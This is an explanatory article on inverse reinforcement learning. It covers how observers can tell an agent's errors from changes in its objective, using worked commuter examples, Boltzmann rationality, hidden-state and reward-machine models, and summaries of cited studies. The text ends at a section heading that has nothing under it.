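# Error or changed objective: explaining inconsistent behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

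## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what inconsistent choices do to it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. These methods represent what the agent wants as a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning solves the reverse problem of finding behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Researchers have applied IRL to laboratory animals, drivers and robots that learn from human demonstrators. Economists developed a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to estimate the preferences behind people's decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

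Two commuters reach the same fork every morning. One, the switcher, takes road A for ten mornings and then road B for ten. The other, the alternator, takes A, B, A, B and so on for twenty. Each has taken A ten times and B ten times, but the switcher seems to have changed her mind around the eleventh morning, while the alternator seems not to care which road he takes, or not to be paying attention. Their records differ only in the order of the choices, which the standard formulation of IRL does not take into account.

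### Rewards, policies and values

That formulation describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward k steps away is weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

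For the commuters, the state is "at the fork on a weekday morning", and the actions are taking road A and taking road B. The reward combines everything the commuter cares about, such as travel time, tolls and the view. Whichever road the commuter takes today, they start at the fork again tomorrow.

The value V^π(s) of a policy is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same total for an agent that first takes a and only then follows π. With the best possible continuation, the action value satisfies

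$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s')\big], \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} Q^{*}(s,a).$$

Here E stands for the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. In every state, an optimal policy chooses only actions whose Q\* equals V\*(s), the highest value available there. Usually only one action attains it, because two actions tie exactly only for special choices of the reward, and a slight change to either value breaks the tie.

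### The inverse problem and the reward that fits everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They saw this as a way to work out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and to help a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it.

Their central result is a test for whether a given reward fits. Suppose that rewards attach to states, so that the reward is a vector R with one entry per state, and label the actions so that the agent's choice is called a\* everywhere. Let P with a subscript be the matrix of transition probabilities for an action. The value of the agent's policy then obeys v = R + γP_{a\*}v, which gives v = (I − γP_{a\*})⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, from any state, to a better expected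 v:

$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

This is a list of linear inequalities, and any constant reward, including R = 0, satisfies all of them. An agent that gets c at every step ends up with c/(1 − γ) no matter what it does, so every behaviour is optimal for it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer watch the agent in as many different environments as the observer likes, and a constant reward is still consistent with the agent's behaviour in all of them. They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes no optimal policy in any environment. They regard this ambiguity as harmless, a matter of the units in which one writes the reward. Their definition of success requires an algorithm to get the answer right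 only when the true reward isn't constant.

Ng and Russell instead added a preference among the rewards that pass the test. Their method looks for an R that maximises the margin by which the agent's action beats the next-best action, summed over states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the entries of R. The penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

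This can work well when the agent is consistent and optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, ran a modern version on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They gave the program the agent's complete optimal policy. It returned a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would be a perfect match in shape), and the best policy under the inferred reward agreed with the agent's in 94% of states. This is only one example on a small grid, but it shows that the constant reward causes little trouble when the agent behaves as the theory assumes.

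### Two actions in one state

Both commuters take A on some mornings and B on others. At the fork, Q\*(A) is r(A) plus γ times the value of being back at the fork tomorrow, and Q\*(B) is r(B) plus the same term. An optimal commuter with a fixed reward would therefore take both routes only if r(A) = r(B), so the theory implies that both commuters are indifferent between A and B. This may be right for the alternator, but it looks wrong for the switcher, who took A for ten mornings and then B for ten.

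Rawat and Rust treat the difficulty as general. The optimal policy almost always picks a single action per state, so different choices in the same observed state are "something the model cannot explain". To account for such choices, econometricians assume that the agent sees part of the state that the observer doesn't. Others assume that the agent sometimes chooses suboptimal actions, usually with lower probability the worse the action is. Both assumptions need separate justification, and neither is part of the problem as Ng and Russell define it.

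A tie between two actions in one state is a small loss, but each tie adds an equation requiring the two actions to lead to successor states of equal expected value. In a world with m states, m − 1 independent equations force v to be the same in every state, and then R is constant too. The damage begins well before that point. In a state where two observed actions tie, the margin between best and next-best is zero, so that state contributes nothing to offset the penalty on large rewards. If the agent has mixed its actions in every state, all the margins vanish and any positive λ makes the solution R = 0, the reward for which Amin and Singh had to make an exception.

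Zhu and colleagues describe this failure in behavioural experiments where an animal pursues one subgoal after another and the best actions for the different subgoals conflict. Solving the linear programme on the whole record is then likely to return r = 0, which they call "useless to the researchers". (Their introduction calls the problem infeasible in such cases. Strictly it never is, because r = 0 always satisfies the constraints; the programme has a solution, just an empty one.)

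To handle this, Zhu and colleagues cut the record into stretches and fit a separate reward to each. Their example is a simulated snake on a 48 × 48 grid that chases a single rewarded cell. When the snake reaches the cell, the reward jumps to another at random, so the snake may go left through a cell at one moment and right through it later, heading for the reward both times. Zhu and colleagues told the program when the reward moved. The switcher's record needs only one cut, after the tenth morning, with A ranked above B before it and B above A after it. The alternator's would need nineteen cuts, and the resulting twenty rewards would add little to what is already in his diary.

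Splitting the record of behaviour can make the inference work again, but someone has to decide where to split it, and each split is a claim that the objective changed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that letting the reward vary over time makes the problem "even more ill-posed", because the ambiguity already present with a fixed reward can now arise at every time step.

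### A fixed reward and a fixed policy are separate assumptions

The standard set-up assumes that neither the reward nor the policy changes over time, and these two assumptions are easy to confuse. A time-invariant reward means that r(s,a) is the same function at every step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes classic IRL as a search for a single, fixed reward function. A time-invariant policy means that π(a|s) is the same whenever the agent returns to state s. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual components as one reward function, one Markov decision process and one stationary policy, together with a model of how the policy depends on the reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, call such a model a planner, a map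 from rewards to policies, and the planner may be flawed.

The two assumptions usually appear together because some time-invariant policy is always optimal when the reward and the world's probabilities are fixed and the process has no end date. An observer who assumes a competent agent with a fixed reward therefore doesn't need a policy that changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) accordingly sorts behaviour into two basic types, in which the agent either follows a static strategy for a fixed objective or has intentions that change over time. The paper also notes that telling noise in a demonstration from a real change of intention requires knowing the order of the choices, which is what distinguishes the two commuters.

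But sorting inconsistent choices into errors and changed objectives leaves out some ordinary cases. The switcher may have wanted the quickest trip all along and learned on the eleventh morning that B is quicker, which would change her policy but not her reward. Giles and Chan study demonstrators of roughly this kind, who get better at a task while the observer watches.

A reward can also change completely without changing the policy. A third commuter takes A for ten mornings because it is fast, then loses interest in speed and takes A for ten more because it runs along the river. An observer at this fork could not detect the change unless something like roadworks made A slow. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward changed, and steady behaviour doesn't establish that it stayed the same.

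A time-invariant policy can still produce varied choices. A commuter who tosses a coin at the fork every morning has the policy π(A) = π(B) = ½ for as long as he keeps tossing. Such a policy fixes the probability of each action in each state, so the only relevant evidence is how many times each action was taken in each state, and these counts are the same for the switcher and the alternator.

### Suboptimality and objective change, defined

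With the assumptions apart, the rival explanations can have exact definitions. Write r_t for the reward function that the agent has at time t and π_t for its policy then. Its suboptimality in state s is the shortfall

$$V^{*}_{r_t}(s) - V^{\pi_t}_{r_t}(s),$$

the best expected total reward available from s minus what the agent's own policy yields, with both totals computed from r_t. For a single action a the corresponding cost is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), again under r_t. The subscript matters, because it means that the standard is the agent's own and belongs to the moment of acting. Someone who will want something else next month makes no mistake today by pursuing what she wants today.

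*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) applies the same kind of gap to several agents. One agent is optimal, the others fall short of it by no more than a known amount, and a candidate reward must satisfy all of those limits. An observer watching a single commuter has no optimal agent to compare her with and no known limit on her errors.

An objective change is a change in the reward function, meaning that r_{t+1} differs from r_t by more than a change of units. A closed road doesn't count because it changes the agent's circumstances, and neither does finding out that B is quicker, because that changes only what the agent knows.

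Suppose that A is worth 10 a morning and B is worth 8, with no discounting. If that reward holds throughout, each commuter loses 2 on every trip on B, or 20 over the twenty mornings. If the values instead swap after the tenth morning, the switcher loses nothing, but the alternator still loses 20 because he takes the worse road five times before the swap and five times after it. A single change of objective can therefore explain all of the switcher's apparent errors, but it leaves the alternator with as many as before.

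This comes close to the intuition about the two records, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the observer picked both the numbers and the date of the swap after seeing the choices. With enough swaps, even the alternator's choices can be explained without any error. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a person can change her mind and also take the wrong turning.

### What a wrong reading costs

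How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using it to imitate a demonstrator from using it to learn a person's preferences. For imitation, the reward has to produce the right behaviour, and whether it matches the demonstrator's real aims is secondary. When the goal is to learn preferences, the reward has to match them, and a wrong model of how behaviour relates to reward can lead to systematically wrong conclusions.

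Some systems already act on inferred preferences. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have also proposed that AI systems could use IRL to learn human values. In an Alignment Forum post written with a co-author, Owain Evans cites this proposal to explain his interest in IRL.

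Suppose a self-driving car takes over the switcher's commute on the twenty-first morning. She may have moved to B because of a misleading sign and still prefer A. In that case, a car that infers a new preference for B will take her by the worse route every day, and because she no longer drives, she makes no new choices that could correct it. Or she may have moved to B because her daughter's new school is on it. Then a car that treats her ten mornings on B as lapses from an established preference for A will take her back to A, against her new preference. A car that uses the standard theory infers r(A) = r(B) and may pick either route.

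Feedback helps with some of this. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a system that carries out a series of tasks for a human, receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises her, and aims to keep those surprises few. The switcher could likewise grab the wheel at the fork, but the car would still have to decide what her correction means for the twenty mornings already on record. The first ten are good evidence of what she wants if she had slipped, but they are out of date if she had changed her mind. Ng and Russell anticipated part of this problem when they named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work, as Jordan Alexander recounts in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

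## Different actions that need neither explanation

Suppose the alternator drops his daughter at a nursery on road B every second morning. He then makes no mistake on any of the twenty mornings and never changes his mind. He looks inconsistent only because the observer defines the state as "at the fork on a weekday morning", which leaves out the child.

Exact ties are too rare to explain cases like this, but the hidden part of the state that Rawat and Rust describe explains them easily. The alternator follows the rule "B on nursery days, A on other days", and an observer who doesn't know which days are nursery days records π(A) = ½.

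### The time left and what the agent believes

A traveller at a railway station wants to catch a flight, which is worth 10 to her. The train costs 1 and takes 50 minutes, and a taxi costs 4 and takes 20. With an hour left, she takes the train, which leaves her with 9 rather than 6. With half an hour left, she takes the taxi, because the train would arrive too late. With ten minutes left, neither would arrive in time, so she saves the fare and goes home. She takes three different actions at the same station, and all three are optimal under the same reward.

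With h steps left, the action value satisfies

$$Q^{*}_{h}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}_{h-1}(s',a').$$

The value depends on h, although the reward doesn't. If the observer adds the time left to the state, the traveller's policy is time-invariant again. (Known end dates also help to identify rewards, which is a matter for the theorems later on.)

But a deadline doesn't explain every late change. In an Alignment Forum post on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and gets a slightly smaller reward the later she finishes. An optimal Alice would work on the first day or never. If she relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth, her behaviour isn't optimal even when the state includes the time, and Steinhardt and Evans attribute her procrastination to a bias in how she weighs delayed rewards.

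Beliefs can also change while the reward stays the same. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk. If she turns the other way the next evening, she seems to have stopped wanting one. Both evenings fit the same rule if the state includes the probability she assigns to the café being open. If a drink is worth 5 to her and the walk is worth −1, she should go whenever that probability is above one fifth.

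Whether the wasted walk was an error depends on whose probabilities go into the expected reward. She lost no expected reward by her own probabilities, but she lost 1 by those of someone who knew the opening hours. Using her own probabilities seems fair, but it gives the observer a lot of freedom, since the observer can't see her beliefs directly either. Steinhardt and Evans also give the example of a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, or have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each possibility leads to a different conclusion about his preferences.

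### An animal that drinks on one visit and explores on the next

An animal keeps returning to a chamber with a water spout, drinking on one visit and ignoring the spout to explore on the next. (Real data of roughly this kind, from mice in a labyrinth, come up later under changing objectives.) If the state is the animal's location, a fixed reward fits this behaviour only if it makes drinking and exploring equally valuable. An observer who lets the reward vary has to switch which action it favours at every visit.

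Now let the state be location and thirst. Drinking is worth 4 to a thirsty animal and nothing to a sated one, and exploring is always worth 1. An animal that drinks is sated at its next visit, and one that explores comes back thirsty. With γ = 0.5, the optimal action values are:

| State | Q\*(drink) | Q\*(explore) |
|---|---|---|
| At the spout, thirsty | 6 | 4 |
| At the spout, sated | 2 | 4 |

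The first entry, for instance, is 4 for the drink plus half of the 4 that the animal can expect from its next visit, when it will be sated. The best policy is to drink when thirsty and explore when sated, which produces the observed sequence without any change in the reward or the policy.

Thirst is a convincing variable to add because researchers can measure and alter it independently of the choices it is meant to explain. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes an experiment that used light to activate thirst-promoting neurons in mice. The stimulated mice licked at water 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for the controls. An hour of stimulation that ended before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking. The current level of thirst therefore seems to be enough to predict drinking, as the theory requires of a state variable.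 Earlier stimulation of hunger neurons does affect later feeding, so for hunger the state would have to include some of the recent past.

The observer's choice of which variable to add also matters. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied sham drinking, in which an animal swallows water that its body never absorbs. Sham drinking quieted the thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes. An observer who recorded the animal's dehydration instead of its thirst would see it stop drinking while still just as dehydrated, and might again conclude that its objective had changed.

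### When a larger state explains and when it relabels

The example generalises. Let m be a variable missing from the observer's state, and suppose that the reward at time t is r_t(s,a) = R(s,m_t,a), where m changes by a fixed rule that may involve chance and may depend on the state and the action. Then R is a time-invariant reward over the pairs (s,m), and all of the standard theory applies to those pairs. A reward that changes by a rule is therefore a fixed reward over a larger state, so whether an objective has changed depends on how the state is described.

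This can go too far, because nothing stops the observer from choosing the date as m. Writing

$$R\big((s,t),a\big) = r_t(s,a)$$

turns any sequence of rewards whatsoever into a single fixed one. The switcher, on this account, has always had the same preference, namely for A up to the tenth morning and for B from the eleventh. That is only a relabelling. Each pair of fork and date occurs once, so nothing that the observer learns on one morning applies to another. The time left before a flight is a better variable because it recurs from trip to trip, and the observer can check whether the traveller takes a taxi the next time she has half an hour.

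A useful test is therefore whether the added variable helps to predict choices other than the ones that suggested it. If the observer infers a "drinking mood" because the animal drank, the mood adds nothing. Thirst passes the test because there is other evidence for it, such as the concentration of the blood. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* states that neurons in the subfornical organ detect this concentration.

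Foresight can also separate the two descriptions. An optimal agent with a fixed reward over the larger state plans for changes in m, so if it is sated now but about to set off for somewhere dry, it should drink before it leaves. If an agent's objective simply changes, on the definition given earlier, it makes no mistake by following its present reward and ignoring the thirst to come. Seeing a hiker fill a bottle when she isn't thirsty is therefore some evidence for the larger state. If she doesn't fill it, her behaviour is harder to interpret, since she may just plan badly.

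### How much would have to be missing?

Often the observer suspects that something is missing from the record but can't say what. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An observer using standard IRL might then conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with doctors who are nearly always right. Benac and colleagues say that choosing between these readings depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and they assume that the doctors are near-optimal.

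They then ask for the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the recorded actions look optimal. Each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, gets its own addition to a shared reward:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here x is the recorded part of the state and the μ_k are reference points among the possible records. The function κ is 1 at a reference point and falls towards 0 with distance, so z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the reward for action a near μ_k. The size of an episode's addition is the sum of the absolute values of its z's.

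An ordinary IRL method first finds the shared reward with every z set to zero. The algorithm then freezes that reward and looks for z's that make the recorded actions probable, penalizing large z's. Without the penalty, the z's could encode the whole sequence of actions. Because the shared reward is frozen, the z's account only for what that reward couldn't explain.

Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, simulated chemotherapy for brain tumours, and the treatment of low blood pressure during 1,684 real intensive-care stays. In the simulations, they knew which facts they had hidden from the algorithm. Accuracy below is the percentage of the experts' actions that the fitted policy matches. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden facts matter.

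| Task | What the observer sees or lacks | Accuracy, standard IRL | Accuracy with additions | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which governs one turn | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which governs two turns | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two facts, one for each turn | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | Sees all but one weak feature | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
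| Chemotherapy | Sees time and two tissue measures | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Sees time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Sees time and weak features | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The sizes are the most persuasive part. In navigation they vary with the number of hidden facts rather than the number of turns. In intensive care, giving the algorithm weak features barely reduces the size, but giving it everything on record cuts the size by more than half. So the measure seems to respond to missing information relevant to the decisions.

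The accuracies are weak evidence that doctors responded to something unrecorded. With 30 reference points and four possible treatments, each intensive-care stay has 120 adjustable numbers, but the dataset contains only about 59 recorded steps per stay. The algorithm is also scored on the same treatments used to fit those numbers. An accuracy of around 90% therefore shows only that the additions can account for most of the inconsistency.

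The hidden factor enters the formula as a change to the reward for one episode, so the same z's could equally describe doctors whose objectives differ a little from patient to patient. Benac and colleagues can call them missing observations because they assume that doctors are near-optimal and share a reward. They measure how much would have to be missing if those assumptions were true. The 5.63 that remains with all recorded features may reflect unrecorded bedside impressions, but it may also reflect disagreement or mistakes.

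### Rewards that depend on history

Sometimes the variable missing from the state is the agent's own past. Suppose a robot has to bring coffee to an office and is rewarded for entering the office only if it went to the coffee machine first. If the state includes only its location, the robot may move away from the office before visiting the machine and towards it afterwards, even from the same state. Standard IRL performs poorly on such tasks. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier work in which standard IRL often found no reward at all.

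A reward machine handles this with a small set of nodes, which represent stages of the task. Each place has a label, such as "coffee" or "office". When the agent arrives somewhere, the label and the current node determine the reward and the next node. Arriving at the office gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in the "has coffee" node and 0 if it is in the starting node. The location and node together form the larger state, and the reward is a fixed function of that state.

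The agent knows which node it is in, but the observer sees neither nodes nor rewards and has to infer the whole machine from behaviour. Topper and colleagues' algorithm proposes a machine, calculates the action values over locations and nodes, and computes how probable the demonstrated actions would be for a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 50. It then changes a few entries of the machine at random and usually keeps the change if the fit improves. Early in the search it often accepts worse machines too, which stops it from settling on one too soon.

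Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small gridworlds by training a new agent on the inferred reward. In the coffee task, the new agent earned an average of 0.68 per episode, against 0.55 for the demonstrator. In a version with weak and strong coffee, it earned 2.0 against 1.37, and in a task that required reaching a charging station, both earned 1.0. The new agent could do better because they had made the demonstrator noisy. They had also given the algorithm the correct number of nodes and the possible reward values, which an observer of a real animal or person wouldn't know.

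Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use the inconsistencies as evidence about the agent's reward machine. One of their examples is a robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order, so its direction in a given cell depends on the room it visited last. Their key lemma is that if the agent's action probabilities in a state differ after two histories, the reward machine must be in different nodes after those histories. A solver for logical constraints looks for the smallest machine that keeps all such pairs of histories apart. The lemma holds because they assume that the agent never errs, that its reward machine stays the same, and that its objective includes a bonus for randomness that makes its optimal policy unique, so a difference in behaviour can only come from memory.

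The alternator's reward machine needs only two nodes, one in which A has the higher reward and one in which B does, and each trip moves the machine to the other node. The switcher's needs eleven. She takes A until she has made ten trips on it and then takes B, so the machine needs a separate node for each count from zero to ten. This reverses the result the observer got by cutting their records into stretches, when she needed one cut and he needed nineteen. A reward machine suits an agent whose wants depend on what it has just done, but it is a clumsy way to describe a single change that came from outside.

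The number of nodes needs a limit, because a machine with a separate node for every history could reproduce any behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels as well as the machine. They prove that histories of up to |S|u² steps are enough for this in a world with |S| states and a machine of at most u nodes. For a grid of 16 cells and four nodes, that is 256 steps, and the theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities after all histories up to that length. They therefore ask the agent for selected continuations instead of waiting for every history to occur.

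### People who vary their answers on purpose

In all the cases so far except ties, the agent has one best action once the state is complete. But some people seem to vary their choices because they want variety in the choices themselves. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries, and repeated questions. One randomly chosen round determined the payment for these choices, so subjects couldn't build a portfolio of winnings by varying their answers.

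When the repetitions were far apart and came without warning, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Later in the experiment, students got the same question three times in a row and were told that it would repeat. Even then, 71% varied their answers, almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

At the end, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had varied their answers. Two assistants sorted the replies and agreed on how to classify 52 of the students who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, and one was indifferent. Nobody reported a mistake. The students were not paid for their explanations and gave them afterwards, so some may have made up a reason.

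Other evidence points the same way, though. On hard questions, the median time for the second and third answers was two seconds, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so the students weren't reconsidering the choice. And 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide for them. Higher stakes made little difference. With payments ten times as large, 13 of 26 Caltech students still varied their answers to a single question. In shorter tests, 34% varied their answers about delayed payments and 42% varied their answers about sharing money with others.

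Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results can't rule out a new random shock to utility at each repetition. Near-indifference seems a less likely explanation. When the repetitions were far apart, only 6% of participants varied their answers to a question where the lotteries differed by half a token in expected value but one was plainly better, while 39% did so on a hard question where the difference was 7.25 tokens. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the persistent variation in *Beyond Noise* and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. They linked it instead to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

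A reward attached to single choices can't represent a preference for mixing, because the average of two action values is never higher than the larger of the two. In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss, a person has several utility functions and judges each option by the one that scores it lowest. Suppose that one lottery scores 10 on one function and 2 on another, that a second lottery scores the reverse, and that a coin toss between them gets the average of their scores on each function. Each lottery alone is worth 2 to her, but the coin toss is worth 6. To represent this preference, the observer has to let the objective depend on the probabilities of the choices or on earlier answers. Standard IRL with a fixed r(s,a) would infer that these students were indifferent, but only one of the 52 said so.

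## A fixed objective pursued imperfectly

None of the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment reported a mistake, but people do make them. A commuter can miss a turning she meant to take. To allow for this, an observer can assume that the agent has a single reward function but a flawed planner. The observer then has to specify the flaw, and a wrong guess can lead them to mistake a habit for a preference, or a short-sighted plan for a different goal.

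### The Boltzmann rule

The most common flawed planner in IRL is Boltzmann rationality. It takes the optimal action values Q\* and makes the agent choose among them noisily:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}.$$

*Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimality. If two actions differ in value by g, the better one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)). At β = 2 this gives:

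| Value gap g | Probability of the better action | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.134 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.119 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.036 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.007 |

The last column gives the expected loss, which is the gap multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse action. A Boltzmann agent's expected loss is greatest when the gap is moderate, because the agent rarely chooses the worse action when the gap is large and loses little by choosing it when the gap is small.

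A Boltzmann agent therefore rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward, and for any β above 0 the best action in a state is also the most probable one there. Its action probabilities depend only on the current state, so a wrong turning today doesn't make another more or less likely tomorrow. This prediction fits neither commuter well. Of the 184,756 ways to order ten trips on A and ten on B, all equally likely for a Boltzmann agent, only two contain a single switch and only two alternate strictly. A constant β also can't represent improvement with practice, which Giles and Chan model separately.

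Researchers have justified the exponential form in two ways, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarises. One is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond certain constraints taken from the observed behaviour. The other treats noise as a way of saving effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can spend a limited amount of energy, set by β, on finding out which are good. A Boltzmann policy is optimal for such an agent. (The same formula also fits an agent that likes randomness and makes no mistakes at all.)

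The rule has an awkward side effect. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on their own values, whatever else is available. A commuter who is indifferent between A and B takes each half the time. If the observer records the two lanes of road B as separate actions, the rule predicts a third for each action, so B's share rises to two thirds. An observer who uses this list, assumes β = 2 and sees her take A half the time will conclude that A is better by 0.35. This kind of objection goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. (*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the rule as violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In fact the rule obeys that principle exactly, which is what causes the trouble.)

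### Inferring a reward from noisy choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the Boltzmann rule into a method of inference. The observer starts with a prior P(R), which gives the probability of each reward function before seeing any behaviour. After the agent takes actions a₁, …, aₙ in states s₁, …, sₙ, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R\mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^{*}_{R}(s_i,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^{*}_{R}(s_i,a')\big)}.$$

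Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, which excludes actions taken just to explore, and that its policy is time-invariant. The second assumption is what lets them multiply the probabilities of separate choices. (The denominators depend on R as well. Ramachandran and Amir fold them into a single constant, and taken literally this makes any record look more probable under a reward that is higher everywhere.)

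A commuter takes road A on 17 mornings and road B on 3. Under the standard theory, the three trips on B imply that she is indifferent between the roads. An observer who assumes β = 2 might instead compare three equally likely rewards, under which A is better by 1, B is better by 1, or the roads are equally good. The record has a probability of about 2 in 10,000 if A is better and about 1 in a million if the roads are equal, and it is practically impossible if B is better. The observer is therefore 99.5% sure that she prefers A. For the switcher and the alternator, the same calculation gives indifference a probability above 99.9%.

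The method can't determine β and the scale of the reward separately. The record of 17 trips to 3 is fitted best by βg = ln(17/3) ≈ 1.73, which gives a gap g of 0.87 at β = 2 or 0.087 at β = 20. As Ramachandran and Amir note, multiplying all rewards by a constant k also multiplies all the action values by k, so dividing β by k restores the original probabilities. The observer has to fix either β or the reward scale, by convention or through the prior.

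This is harmless for one commuter in one period, but it matters more if her share of trips on the better road later falls from 88% to 55%. She may have become ten times noisier, or the difference between the roads may matter to her only a tenth as much. If all her rewards have shrunk by the same factor, then under the earlier definition only the units have changed, not her objective. But if she is as careful as before in her other choices, the value she places on these two roads must have changed.

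Ramachandran and Amir's framework also explains the penalty in Ng and Russell's method. If the observer knows the agent's complete optimal policy and has a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's method returns. Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods in random simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, using one demonstrator that had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy and another that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the method tolerates some error in its assumptions, but both were close to optimal.

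### When carefulness varies by state

A commuter may be alert at one junction and half asleep at the next. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, allows for this by replacing β with a function β(s). Taking the better road 55% of the time can then mean a gap in value of 0.1 at a junction where β = 2, or a gap of 1 where β = 0.2.

A single person's behaviour can't separate these cases, as Lerner acknowledges. An observer can pick any positive β(s), divide the log-odds of her choices in each state by it, and get a set of value gaps that some reward r(s,a) will produce. These rewards all make the same action best in each state, but they differ in how much each choice matters. A toll worth 0.5 on the better road should make her switch if the value gap was 0.1, but not if it was 1.

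Lerner's remedy is to watch several people who share a goal but are careless in different places. This works only because Lerner also restricts the reward and β(s) to weighted sums of features of the state. In this model β(s) multiplies the reward for each state visited, so without the restriction the observer could double a state's reward, halve everyone's β there and predict the same behaviour. There is little evidence for the method so far. It recovered the right parameters for simulated agents in a small grid, but those agents were built to follow the model, and Lerner had not yet run the planned tests on human data.

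### Mistakes that come in runs

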